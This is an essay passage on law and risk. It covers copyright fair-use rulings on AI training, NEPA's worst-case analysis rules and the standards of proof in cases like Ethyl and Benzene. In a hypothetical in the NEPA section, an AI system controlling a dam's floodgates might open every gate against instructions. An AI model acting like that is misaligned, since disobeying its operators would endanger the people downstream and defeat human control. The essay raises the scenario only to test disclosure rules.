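The comparison with a world without the copying is the hardest of these to make. Suppose AI-written thrillers would reduce a novelist's income by 30% if developers trained on copyrighted novels, and by 25% if they used only books out of copyright. The copying would then account for only 5 percentage points of the loss. Chhabria expected a model trained without copyrighted books to lag well behind one trained with them, but the authors had offered no evidence of how this would affect their sales.

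He thought it "possible, even likely" that Llama would harm book sales, and acknowledged that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". He would have left the issue to a jury if the authors had offered any evidence that could support a finding in their favour, so the standard they failed to meet was fairly low.

Chhabria's treatment of Meta's evidence is open to criticism. Meta had the burden of presenting evidence that its copying did not threaten the market, but its expert had looked only at sales soon after one release, which are weak evidence of what later and better models will do. Chhabria conceded that Meta had not ruled out future harm, but he decided the fourth factor in its favor because the authors had no evidence to counter the study. A study of past sales was therefore enough to require the authors to produce evidence of future harm. That requirement is reasonable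 for sales figures, which authors and their publishers have, but less reasonable for evidence of what Llama can write and how much the books improved it, because Meta is in a better position to test both.

A better-prepared plaintiff could fill many of these gaps. Economists could compare sales before and after AI-written books appeared, in genres that attracted many of them and genres that attracted few. Researchers could also train two small models, one with copyrighted books and one without, and test which model's stories readers would pay for.

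### Does competition from AI-written works count as harm?

Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, another judge in the same court had rejected the dilution theory. The authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* argued that training AI models on their books would lead to an explosion of competing works. Judge William Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could do the same, and that copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition. Sales figures would not have changed his mind, because he was deciding what kinds of loss count. (He did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later settled that claim for $1.5 billion.)

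Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Meta and several law professors took a position closer to Alsup's, arguing that a model's outputs matter only if they infringe copyright.

Alsup's analogy reflects the important principle that copyright protects an author's words but not ideas, genres or styles, so a novelist who learns from Christie and wins over her readers owes her nothing. Chhabria answers that the developer made unauthorised copies to build the competitor, and that the content of those copies made the competitor better. This fits the wording of the Copyright Act, under which judges consider the effect of "the use" on the potential market, without requiring that the effect come from a second infringement. But Chhabria's distinction between a model and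 a class of schoolchildren is mainly one of scale, and he did not say how much competition would be too much.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and can't bind judges, had taken a similar view in May 2025. In a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, the Office argued that the fourth factor covers any effect on a work's potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI output create a serious risk of dilution. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The Office also wanted to count lost licence fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop, but both Californian judges refused to count them. The Office predicted dilution from how the technology works. Chhabria found that kind of prediction persuasive, but wrote that courts cannot decide cases on "general understandings".

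### Is the licensing argument circular?

The usual objection to counting lost licence fees is that the argument is circular. A copyright owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. If losing the fee were enough to make the use unfair, the owner would win every case, because no unlicensed user has paid one.

The objection is right that an unpaid fee does not by itself prove harm. A novelist could charge reviewers for quotations, but a critic who refused to pay would not have damaged a real market. Some courts therefore look for evidence of a market beyond the owner's wish to charge. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) concerned company scientists who photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It counted the publisher's loss because Texaco could have bought a licence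 through a clearing house.

Under this test, courts decide from evidence whether a market exists, but the reasoning is still partly circular because their rulings influence which markets develop. Chhabria predicted that licensing markets would probably arise if developers had to choose between buying licences and doing without copyrighted books. A company that buys a licence just to avoid a lawsuit also helps create the market that owners will later cite against its competitors.

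A better question is whether losing the fees would affect what people create. If Meta had spent its $100 million on a million books, each would have earned $100, which is unlikely to determine whether someone writes a novel. For the publisher of a specialised database, licence fees might pay for much of the work. Comparing what people would produce with and without the fees avoids the circularity, but it requires the kind of evidence the authors lacked on dilution.

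Chhabria refused to treat lost licence fees as a harm, yet he expected most developers to end up paying for licences. These positions are consistent because he saw the flood of competing books as the harm and the licence fee as compensation to authors for it.

### A rival to Westlaw

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 as the first US appeals court ruling in an AI training case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. It competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the legal points in each opinion.

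The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware recorded that Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content and that Thomson Reuters had refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then paid another company for about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several possible answers. The memos' drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves upheld the ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that its use was not fair. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms had switched. The judges had little to predict because they already knew that the product worked and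 that Westlaw's customers would buy it. Brinsa reports that Thomson Reuters won the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had damaged a market for AI training data. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, accepted this in February 2025 because, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor*, Ross had failed to show that no such market existed. Bibas thus held the lack of evidence against Ross, while Chhabria held it against the authors four months later. Their decisions on licence fees are easier to reconcile, since Bibas did not think Ross's use was transformative and Chhabria excluded lost fees only for transformative uses.

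Commentators disagree about whether the appeals court relied on licensing too. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports a general rule that training is not fair use when a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Announcing the decision, Montgomery-Reeves gave narrower reasons. She wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used them for a very similar purpose. Her summary does not mention licence fees and fits Brinsa's account better. Even if the judges gave licensing some weight, these reasons do not support a rule that a market for training data is enough to defeat fair use.

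The ruling also raises the question of whether the copying itself would have caused Westlaw's losses. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million court opinions that were free of copyright. Brinsa reports that the judges counted this against Ross because "ease is not a justification for copying". But if Ross could have built an equally good product from the free opinions, Westlaw would eventually have lost the same customers to a lawful competitor. The copying would have harmed Westlaw only by getting Ross to the market sooner or more cheaply. Chhabria expected the thirteen authors to make the same comparison between outcomes with and without the copying.

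The decision leaves market dilution unsettled. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity had raised the theory in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, but Ross's system only retrieved existing passages and could not flood a market with new writing. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI lawsuits to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

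### A ruling for thirteen people

The ruling in *Kadrey* binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action. Anyone else whose books Meta used can sue with better evidence. Chhabria wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", and his ruling does not establish that training on copyrighted books is legal. His prediction that developers will usually lose doesn't bind other judges. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial judges in its own region, but not those in California, where many AI companies are based.

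Lawsuits over larger AI dangers could end the same way. A judge might find a theory of catastrophe plausible and still rule for the developer because nobody had shown that its model could cause one. Such a ruling would not mean that the model was safe, and another plaintiff could sue with better tests.

### What each approach risks

If judges insist on evidence of lost sales, as in *Kadrey*, good evidence may come too late. Writers who cannot earn a living will find other work, and damages awarded later won't produce the books they would have written. Under this approach, the outcome also depends heavily on which plaintiffs sue first and how well their lawyers prepare. Alsup's approach is more predictable, but it would give authors no remedy even if AI-written books took over a genre and publishers could prove why.

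Judges who presume harm are more likely to find it where none would have occurred, as they might have done with the video recorder. In copyright, this error usually does less damage than a mistaken injunction, because the developer can often pay for a licence and carry on. Chhabria dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that losing these cases would stop AI development. But developers could still owe damages for past copying. US law normally allows between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages for a million eligible books could range from $750 million to $150 billion.

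Counting lost licence fees carries a different danger, because an established company can make it harder for a competitor to enter the market by refusing to license its material. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and then sued it. Brinsa reports that the cost of the lawsuit led Ross to close its service in 2021, about five years before the appeals court ruled on whether Ross's copying was fair.

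## What must an agency study when the consequences are unknown?

The writers in *Kadrey* lost because they had to supply evidence of future harm and had hardly any. American environmental law instead puts the duty to investigate on the government agency that wants to act. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires the environmental impact statements that the plaintiffs in *Winter* accused the Navy of failing to prepare. Such a statement must cover the expected effects, the unavoidable harms, the alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency publishes a draft and must respond to criticism in the final version. For smaller projects, a shorter environmental assessment may be enough.

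NEPA does not require an agency to choose the safest option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". NEPA would have allowed the Forest Service to approve the resort even if it expected the entire local mule deer herd to disappear, as long as it had studied and disclosed the loss. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, can forbid a project outright. Under NEPA, the strength of the evidence determines only whether the agency has to write about a danger.

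### The worst-case rule

An agency could try to escape this duty by pleading that nobody knew what would happen. In 1973, the D.C. Circuit held that agencies had to make reasonable forecasts and could not dismiss every question about the future as a "crystal ball inquiry". The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees the Act, went further in a 1978 regulation. An agency that lacked information about a significant harm had to follow these steps:

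1. Disclose that the information was missing.
2. Obtain the information if it was essential to a choice between alternatives and the cost was not exorbitant.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to obtain the information, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the project was to go ahead anyway, analyse the worst case and say how likely or unlikely it was.

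CEQ gave the example of a cooling system that might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, along with milder and more likely outcomes.

The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). Developers wanted to build an oil terminal inside Galveston Bay in Texas for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons, more than six times the average size of the tankers already using the bay. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing relied on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the work, had modelled only the first 24 hours of an average spill, which was as far ahead as scientists could then predict. It still concluded that any spill would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole.

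The Sierra Club wanted the Corps to study the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo. The Corps argued that this was too remote to require study, and the trial judge called such an analysis guesswork. The appeals judges disagreed with both. The rule required the agency to describe a disaster even if it was improbable, and to indicate how improbable it was. Officials could then take the low probability into account when they made their decision. The analysis needed a factual basis, which known tides and currents provided. Projections beyond the first 24 hours could not meet the scientific standards of the rest of the statement, because the rule applied where knowledge ran out. The Corps could still approve the terminal once it had written the analysis.

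### Why CEQ dropped the rule

In 1983, CEQ proposed guidance under which an agency would have to analyse the worst case only if the harm passed a threshold of probability. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulation, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983) that this would defeat the purpose of the analysis. He argued that the analysis was useful mainly for improbable disasters, since nobody would build a nuclear plant that had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years. He pointed out that nuclear regulators had long treated the most severe class of accident as too improbable to happen. They began to require study of such accidents after the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yost also counted fewer than five published court decisions on worst-case analysis in the rule's first four years, which suggested that the rule was not much of a burden.

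CEQ withdrew the guidance, but the complaints continued. The risk researcher Paul Slovic told CEQ that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis", and others objected that the task had no limit, since someone who has imagined a tanker losing all its oil can add a hurricane, and then a second tanker. In *Worst Case Analysis*, Masterman (1989), a former EPA lawyer, predicted that officials would disregard conjecture, so requiring it would make environmental concerns count for less. She described a 1984 case about spraying herbicides in forests. No one had established a safe dose, so the Ninth Circuit told two agencies to assume in their worst-case analyses that the chemicals caused cancer, whether or not credible data supported this.

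The Galveston and herbicide cases involved different kinds of uncertainty. In Galveston, everyone agreed that a supertanker could lose all its oil, and the ship's size limited how large the spill could be, but nobody knew how far the damage would spread. With the herbicides, it was uncertain whether the chemicals could cause the harm. Slovic's objection is stronger when the agency has to assume the mechanism than when a known mechanism and a physical limit define the worst case.

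CEQ replaced the rule in 1986. It explained in the Federal Register (1986) that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to disclose gaps and fill them if the cost was not exorbitant. If a gap remained, the statement had to:

1. say that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. explain why it mattered
3. summarise the existing credible scientific evidence
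4. evaluate the possible harm using theories or research methods "generally accepted in the scientific community"

A catastrophe with a low probability counted as "reasonably foreseeable" only if the analysis of it was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture", and fell within the "rule of reason". Under that rule, agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. CEQ declined to define credible evidence because the regulation covered so many kinds of project. Agencies could not rely only on the most reassuring expert, because they also had to report responsible opposing views that met the same scientific criteria.

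The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway, including one for the mule deer in the ski resort case, because it thought the 1978 rule had only restated what earlier court decisions required. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Methow Valley*. It held that the earlier decisions had required agencies to describe uncertain effects, but not through a worst-case analysis, and that CEQ had good reasons for changing its regulation.

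### One dam under both rules

The two rules had much in common, but they differed on what could keep a catastrophe out of the statement.

| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Obtain it if it is essential and the cost is not exorbitant | Same |
| Improbable catastrophe | Include it if there is some factual basis for projecting it | Include it if credible scientific evidence supports the analysis |
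| What the agency writes | The worst case | A summary of the evidence and an evaluation by accepted methods |
| Probability | Must give an indication | May give one |
| Weighing the project against the risk | While preparing the statement | Afterwards, when making the decision |

Suppose a federal agency wants an AI system to control the floodgates of a large dam. A critic warns that the system might open every gate at once during a storm. Engineers can calculate that the flood would do $5 billion in damage, but nobody can say how likely the system is to cause it.

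Under the Fifth Circuit's reading of the 1978 rule, the agency would have to describe the flood, because the gates can open, the system controls them, and engineers know where the water would go. The agency would also have to give some indication of the probability, even if it could only say that the flood seemed unlikely and that nobody could reliably measure the risk.

Under the 1986 rule, the result would depend on the evidence about the AI system. If the system had opened the gates in a simulator against instructions, even once in 10,000 runs, the agency would find it hard to leave the flood out of its study. If the critic had only a theoretical argument that advanced AI systems may disobey their operators, the agency could call it conjecture, unless scientists generally accepted the theory. The calculation of the flood damage would be equally sound in both cases.

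That calculation is useful even without a probability. If a manual lock on the gates would prevent the flood and cost $5 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the flood is above about 0.1%. Officials could then ask whether they were confident that the chance was lower than that. Under the 1986 rule, they might never see the $5 billion figure. But the 1978 rule would do little to stop the critic from adding a chemical plant downstream to the scenario, then a hospital, and then a failed evacuation.

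### Nuclear waste and terrorism

Around the time the Fifth Circuit was requiring a worst-case analysis for oil, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assume something close to a best case for nuclear waste. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that certain long-lived wastes would release no radioactivity after burial, although the United States had no permanent repository where this could be tested. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court unanimously upheld this "zero-release" assumption. It reasoned that the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty when it made the rule, and that the zero was one figure in a table that overestimated some other releases. The Court added that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

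The ruling is defensible because NEPA requires disclosure and the NRC had disclosed its doubts. But the licensing boards then used the zero figure for one plant after another without reconsidering it. Someone who read only a later impact statement would have seen the figure but little sign of how uncertain it was.

Appeals courts later disagreed about whether the NRC had to study the risk of terrorism. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the NRC had refused to study a possible attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, partly because it could not calculate the probability. The Ninth Circuit held that a risk is not remote just because nobody can quantify it. The judges also noted that the NRC was working to protect nuclear plants against such attacks at the time, which was hard to reconcile with calling them speculative.

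The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, in a case about renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. It held that the licence would not be a close enough cause of an attack, because terrorists would have to decide to carry it out. It added that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and found that an attack would probably do no worse damage. The Ninth Circuit's ruling made little practical difference at Diablo Canyon, where the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, found no significant impact and kept its approval.

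The Ninth Circuit was more convincing on probability, since an agency that spends money to prevent an event can hardly call it pure conjecture. The Third Circuit's view of causation would matter a great deal for AI, because an agency that followed it could leave all harms from deliberate misuse of a model out of its study, and many of the harms that people fear would be of this kind.

### Seven County and the missing regulations

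The Supreme Court greatly reduced what courts may demand of agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the board should still have said more about the extra drilling in Utah and the refining of the oil elsewhere, but all eight justices who took part disagreed.

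According to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), judges must now give agencies "substantial deference" and accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency must study the project before it, but not separate projects, even foreseeable ones. A flawed environmental impact statement does not automatically cancel the project's approval. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had written the tyre decision as an appeals judge, wrote the majority opinion in Seven County. Mondaq quotes his complaint that intrusive judges had led agencies to spend ever more time on ever longer statements.

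The government also withdrew CEQ's regulations, including the provisions on missing information. It did so through an interim rule in early 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). Agencies now follow their own procedures, some of which are only guidance. Carlton Fields' *NEPA Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews* (2025) points out that plaintiffs used to rely on the binding regulations to show what an impact statement lacked, and that guidance is much harder to enforce. Since 2023, the Act itself has required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not say whether these include an improbable catastrophe, a question the 1986 regulation had settled for every agency.

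Agencies have usually won in court, both before and after *Seven County*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* puts their success rate at about 80% for appeals between 2013 and 2022. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts the appeals decisions of 2025, which the table splits into those before and after the ruling. WilmerHale's count also includes trial courts.

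| Decisions | Source | Number | Agency won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, 2025, before *Seven County* | Danko and colleagues | 19 | 11 (58%) |
| Appeals, 2025, after *Seven County* | Danko and colleagues | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Trial and appeals courts, first year after *Seven County* | WilmerHale | 44 | Over 80% |

The 92% is based on only 12 cases. With their old 80% chance of winning each case, agencies would still have won at least 11 of the 12 about 27% of the time. However, Danko (2026) reported in *Recent U.S. Case Law* that agencies had won every appeals decision so far in 2026. Success rates can also hide a change in the law, because plaintiffs who expect judges to defer to agencies may bring only their strongest cases.

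The judges' reasoning is better evidence of a change. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) quotes a D.C. Circuit decision: "the era of searching NEPA Review is over—or at least it should be". Courts cancelled only three approvals between *Seven County* and March 2026. Agencies still lose when they omit something basic. In two such cases, the Forest Service had concluded that logging would not significantly affect grizzly bears, but it had not said exactly where it would build dozens of miles of road.

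Environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided, according to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. In December 2025, the House passed a bill that would restrict the Act further by writing *Seven County*'s deference to agencies into the statute. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) considers the Act already "dramatically weakened" and finds it remarkable that reformers still prioritize weakening it more.

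### Was the disclosure worth the delay?

Disclosure sometimes led to action that the Act did not require. After the ski resort study predicted worse air pollution and harm to the deer, the Forest Service, EPA, the state and the county agreed on measures to limit the damage. Nuclear regulators began to study severe accidents after the worst-case rule came in, although Three Mile Island was probably the stronger reason. The total benefit of disclosure is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of the projects that officials dropped or redesigned after seeing the likely effects.

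The delays are easier to measure. CEQ found in 2020 that an impact statement took four and a half years on average. When opponents sued and appealed, the case ended an average of 4.2 years after the review was published, according to the Breakthrough Institute. But few projects reach an appeals court, and building can sometimes continue during the case. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb 2026) criticises the recent cuts but accepts that they grew partly from good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

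Little of this delay can be due to worst-case analysis, which was required for less than a decade and applied to few projects. The rule delayed projects mainly when judges stopped them until the agency had written the analysis, as the Ninth Circuit did with the herbicide spraying. Describing one more disaster may take a few weeks, but leaving it out could delay a project for years, so agencies had reason to include everything. Since *Seven County*, judges have been more willing to let a project continue while the agency corrects its statement. A worst-case rule would therefore cause less delay today than when CEQ abolished it.

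The ban on conjecture keeps out baseless fears, but it can also exclude a danger that is real and new. Scientists may not have accepted methods for studying a hazard that has never occurred. The 1986 rule could still cover some unprecedented disasters. It could have applied to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider because mainstream physicists had published the theory that predicted them. The rule works less well when specialists take a danger seriously but disagree about how to study it. In those cases, the agency that wants the project also judges whether the evidence is credible, and after *Seven County* a court will seldom overrule it.

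NEPA applies to very little AI development, because a private company that trains a model is not taking a federal action. If the company's data centre needs a federal permit, the permitting agency may have to study the centre's effects on water and air, but under *Seven County* it could almost certainly ignore what the models trained there might do. Any duty to disclose the models' dangers would have to come from laws written for AI.

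Such a law could avoid the main weaknesses of both CEQ rules. It could require a developer to describe a catastrophe whenever someone can explain step by step how it might happen, and to state how strong the evidence is for each step. In the dam example, the developer would report that the flood calculation is reliable and that the evidence of disobedience is weak. A critic who wanted to add a failed evacuation would have to explain what would cause it. The threshold formula supports a low bar here, because a false alarm would take up some staff time and add a few unnecessary pages, as long as a gap in the report did not automatically halt the project.

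## How much proof does an agency need before it may regulate?

NEPA requires agencies to describe possible harms but gives them no power to prevent those harms. Other American statutes let agencies restrict a product or stop a polluter, and the wording of each statute largely determines how much proof an agency needs. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Occupational Safety and Health Act became law in the same week, but courts have demanded much more evidence under the workplace law.

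### Fibres in Lake Superior

In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste from its iron ore plant at Silver Bay, Minnesota, into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres that closely resembled asbestos, and some of them reached the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Workers who had inhaled asbestos had high rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was dangerous. In April 1974, a trial judge ordered the company to stop dumping immediately, but appeals judges suspended the order within days.

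The federal government could act against water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons". In its full decision in *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit held unanimously that this covered potential as well as actual harm. The judges acknowledged that they could not call harm more likely than not. But under an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" the fibres might cause cancer, and this justified a "reasonable medical concern". The court required the company to stop the dumping within a reasonable time, not immediately.

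The weak evidence therefore affected the remedy but not the finding of danger. The company employed more than 3,000 people, and an immediate halt would have put them out of work even if the fibres were harmless. Giving the company time to build a disposal site on land greatly reduced the damage a false alarm would do, so a lower probability of harm was enough to justify acting. It also meant that people might keep swallowing a carcinogen until the dumping stopped, which happened in 1980. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer among Duluth's residents.

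### "Will endanger"

Lead in petrol raised the same problem on a national scale. Refiners had added lead since 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and by the 1970s car exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in American air. The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, EPA ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. Lead and petrol companies sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. All nine of the court's judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

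The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it. He also compared the phrase with another section of the Act, which covered pollutants that have "an adverse effect" on health. That section required proof that a pollutant was already doing harm, because listing one required the states to take a long series of measures. Wright concluded that Congress had chosen different words because it wanted EPA to act earlier against fuel additives.

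The Ethyl Corporation then argued that the harm must at least be probable, but Wright refused to set any fixed probability. He wrote that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. For example, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths both amount to ten expected deaths. He described the probability needed to justify regulation as inversely proportional to the severity of the harm. The threshold formula gives nearly the same result when a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, because *C*/(*C* + *H*) is then close to *C*/*H*. But Wright's version leaves out *C*, the cost of acting needlessly.

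### Many weak studies

Researchers struggled to isolate the effect of lead from petrol because people also absorbed lead from food, and many children swallowed flakes of old paint. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They also could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to find out what a lifetime's exposure would do.

EPA combined several kinds of evidence. It calculated how much airborne lead would raise the lead in a typical person's blood to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, the level it considered a warning sign, and found that much in the air in parts of large cities. Surveys within individual cities found more lead in the blood of people who breathed more of it. Two laboratory experiments that controlled or accounted for the volunteers' diets gave results close to EPA's calculations. For children, EPA relied partly on the hypothesis that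 lead from exhaust settled in dust and that toddlers ate the dust.

The majority held that EPA could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" taken together. A simple calculation supports this reasoning. Suppose someone thinks a substance is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and five independent studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if it is harmful. The odds of harm rise from even to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. The calculation fails if the studies share a flaw. None of the population surveys had measured how much lead people ate, so ten more surveys with the same flaw might have added little. The two experiments were especially valuable because they did not have that flaw.

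The companies also wanted EPA to show that lead from petrol was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright compared this to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does by itself in a suicide attempt. If food and petrol each put 30 micrograms of lead into the blood, the total of 60 is dangerous, although neither source would be dangerous alone.

### The dissent, and what happened to the lead

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, agreed that EPA could take other sources of lead into account. But he thought the agency had to prove each step by which lead got from petrol into the bloodstream, and then that the added lead caused a significant health hazard. He rejected Wright's distinction between assessing risks and finding facts, arguing that even professional gamblers base their odds on facts. He also argued that any serious danger should have left evidence after 50 years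 of leaded petrol. Wright answered that emissions had been at their present level for at most 20 years.

Wilkey also objected strongly to EPA's procedure. Every other government department that commented on EPA's earlier drafts had criticised its health claims. EPA then turned to new studies, some of them unpublished, and issued the rule without a formal period for comment on them. It was hurrying partly because a court had ordered it to decide within 30 days. Judge George MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, accepted that the statute was precautionary but wanted EPA to show a danger with a "demonstrable basis in fact". He would have sent the rule back to EPA for comment.

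Later evidence strongly supported EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by 37%. Leaded petrol use fell partly because new cars had catalytic converters that needed lead-free fuel, but that doesn't weaken the evidence that lead from exhaust entered people's bodies. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. US health officials now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, less than a tenth of EPA's warning level, and know of no safe amount.

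Some of the best evidence became available only because people started using less lead. EPA might never have got that evidence if it had waited for it before acting. This does not answer Wilkey's procedural objection, since an agency can be right about a danger and still deny its critics a fair chance to test the evidence.

### The Benzene case

The U.S. Supreme Court demanded more in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many industrial products, and high exposures cause leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without first establishing that 10 was dangerous. Under its general policy, OSHA presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise,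 and it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

One study that influenced OSHA found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases among workers at two Ohio plants. It wrongly suggested that these workers had generally breathed no more than 15 parts per million of benzene. The mistake hardly mattered under OSHA's policy, because the agency would have set the same limit even without evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

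The justices struck down the new limit five to four, but no single explanation had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, relied on the statute's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since people consider driving safe enough. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how much safety to require.

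Stevens placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. OSHA did not have to show that any particular worker would probably die. The standard of proof applied to the existence of a risk, as it did in *Sony*, where the film studios had to prove a "meaningful likelihood" of harm.

Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

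The examples are hard to compare because one concerns a single drink and the other regular exposure. Someone who takes five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 of them. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 7,800. If all 226 million Americans of 1980 had drunk that much, the water would have killed more than one of them a day on average. The D.C. Circuit had the same difficulty with methyl bromide, when it changed from annual to lifetime risk. Stevens's examples also leave a millionfold gap between the clearly insignificant risk and the probably significant one. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, but OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark.

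Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by three others, dissented. For toxic substances, the statute required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, "that no employee will suffer material impairment of health". It did not mention significant risk, and Marshall accused the plurality of inventing that requirement. He also thought OSHA had examined the evidence thoroughly and reasonably concluded that nobody could yet calculate the danger at low doses. He argued that requiring a finding that science could not support placed "the burden of medical uncertainty" on workers.

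Marshall was right that the words "significant risk" do not appear in the provision. But his reading would have allowed OSHA to spend almost any feasible sum to remove a trace of any carcinogen. Stevens's reading avoids that result, though it makes it hard for OSHA to act when the evidence is too poor to estimate the risk.

### One solvent under both tests

Suppose 100,000 workers use a new solvent. Scientists think there is a 30% chance that it causes cancer at the levels these workers breathe. If it does, it will kill 1 in 200 of them, or 500 people. Otherwise, it is harmless. Protective equipment would prevent all the deaths and cost $200 million.

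| Test | What the agency can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl*: is there a significant risk, considering probability and severity together? | A 30% chance of 500 deaths | It may regulate |
| *Benzene*, if "risk" means the average over both possibilities | 1.5 deaths per 1,000 workers | It may regulate |
| *Benzene*, if the solvent itself must more likely than not be dangerous | A 30% chance that it is | It may not regulate |

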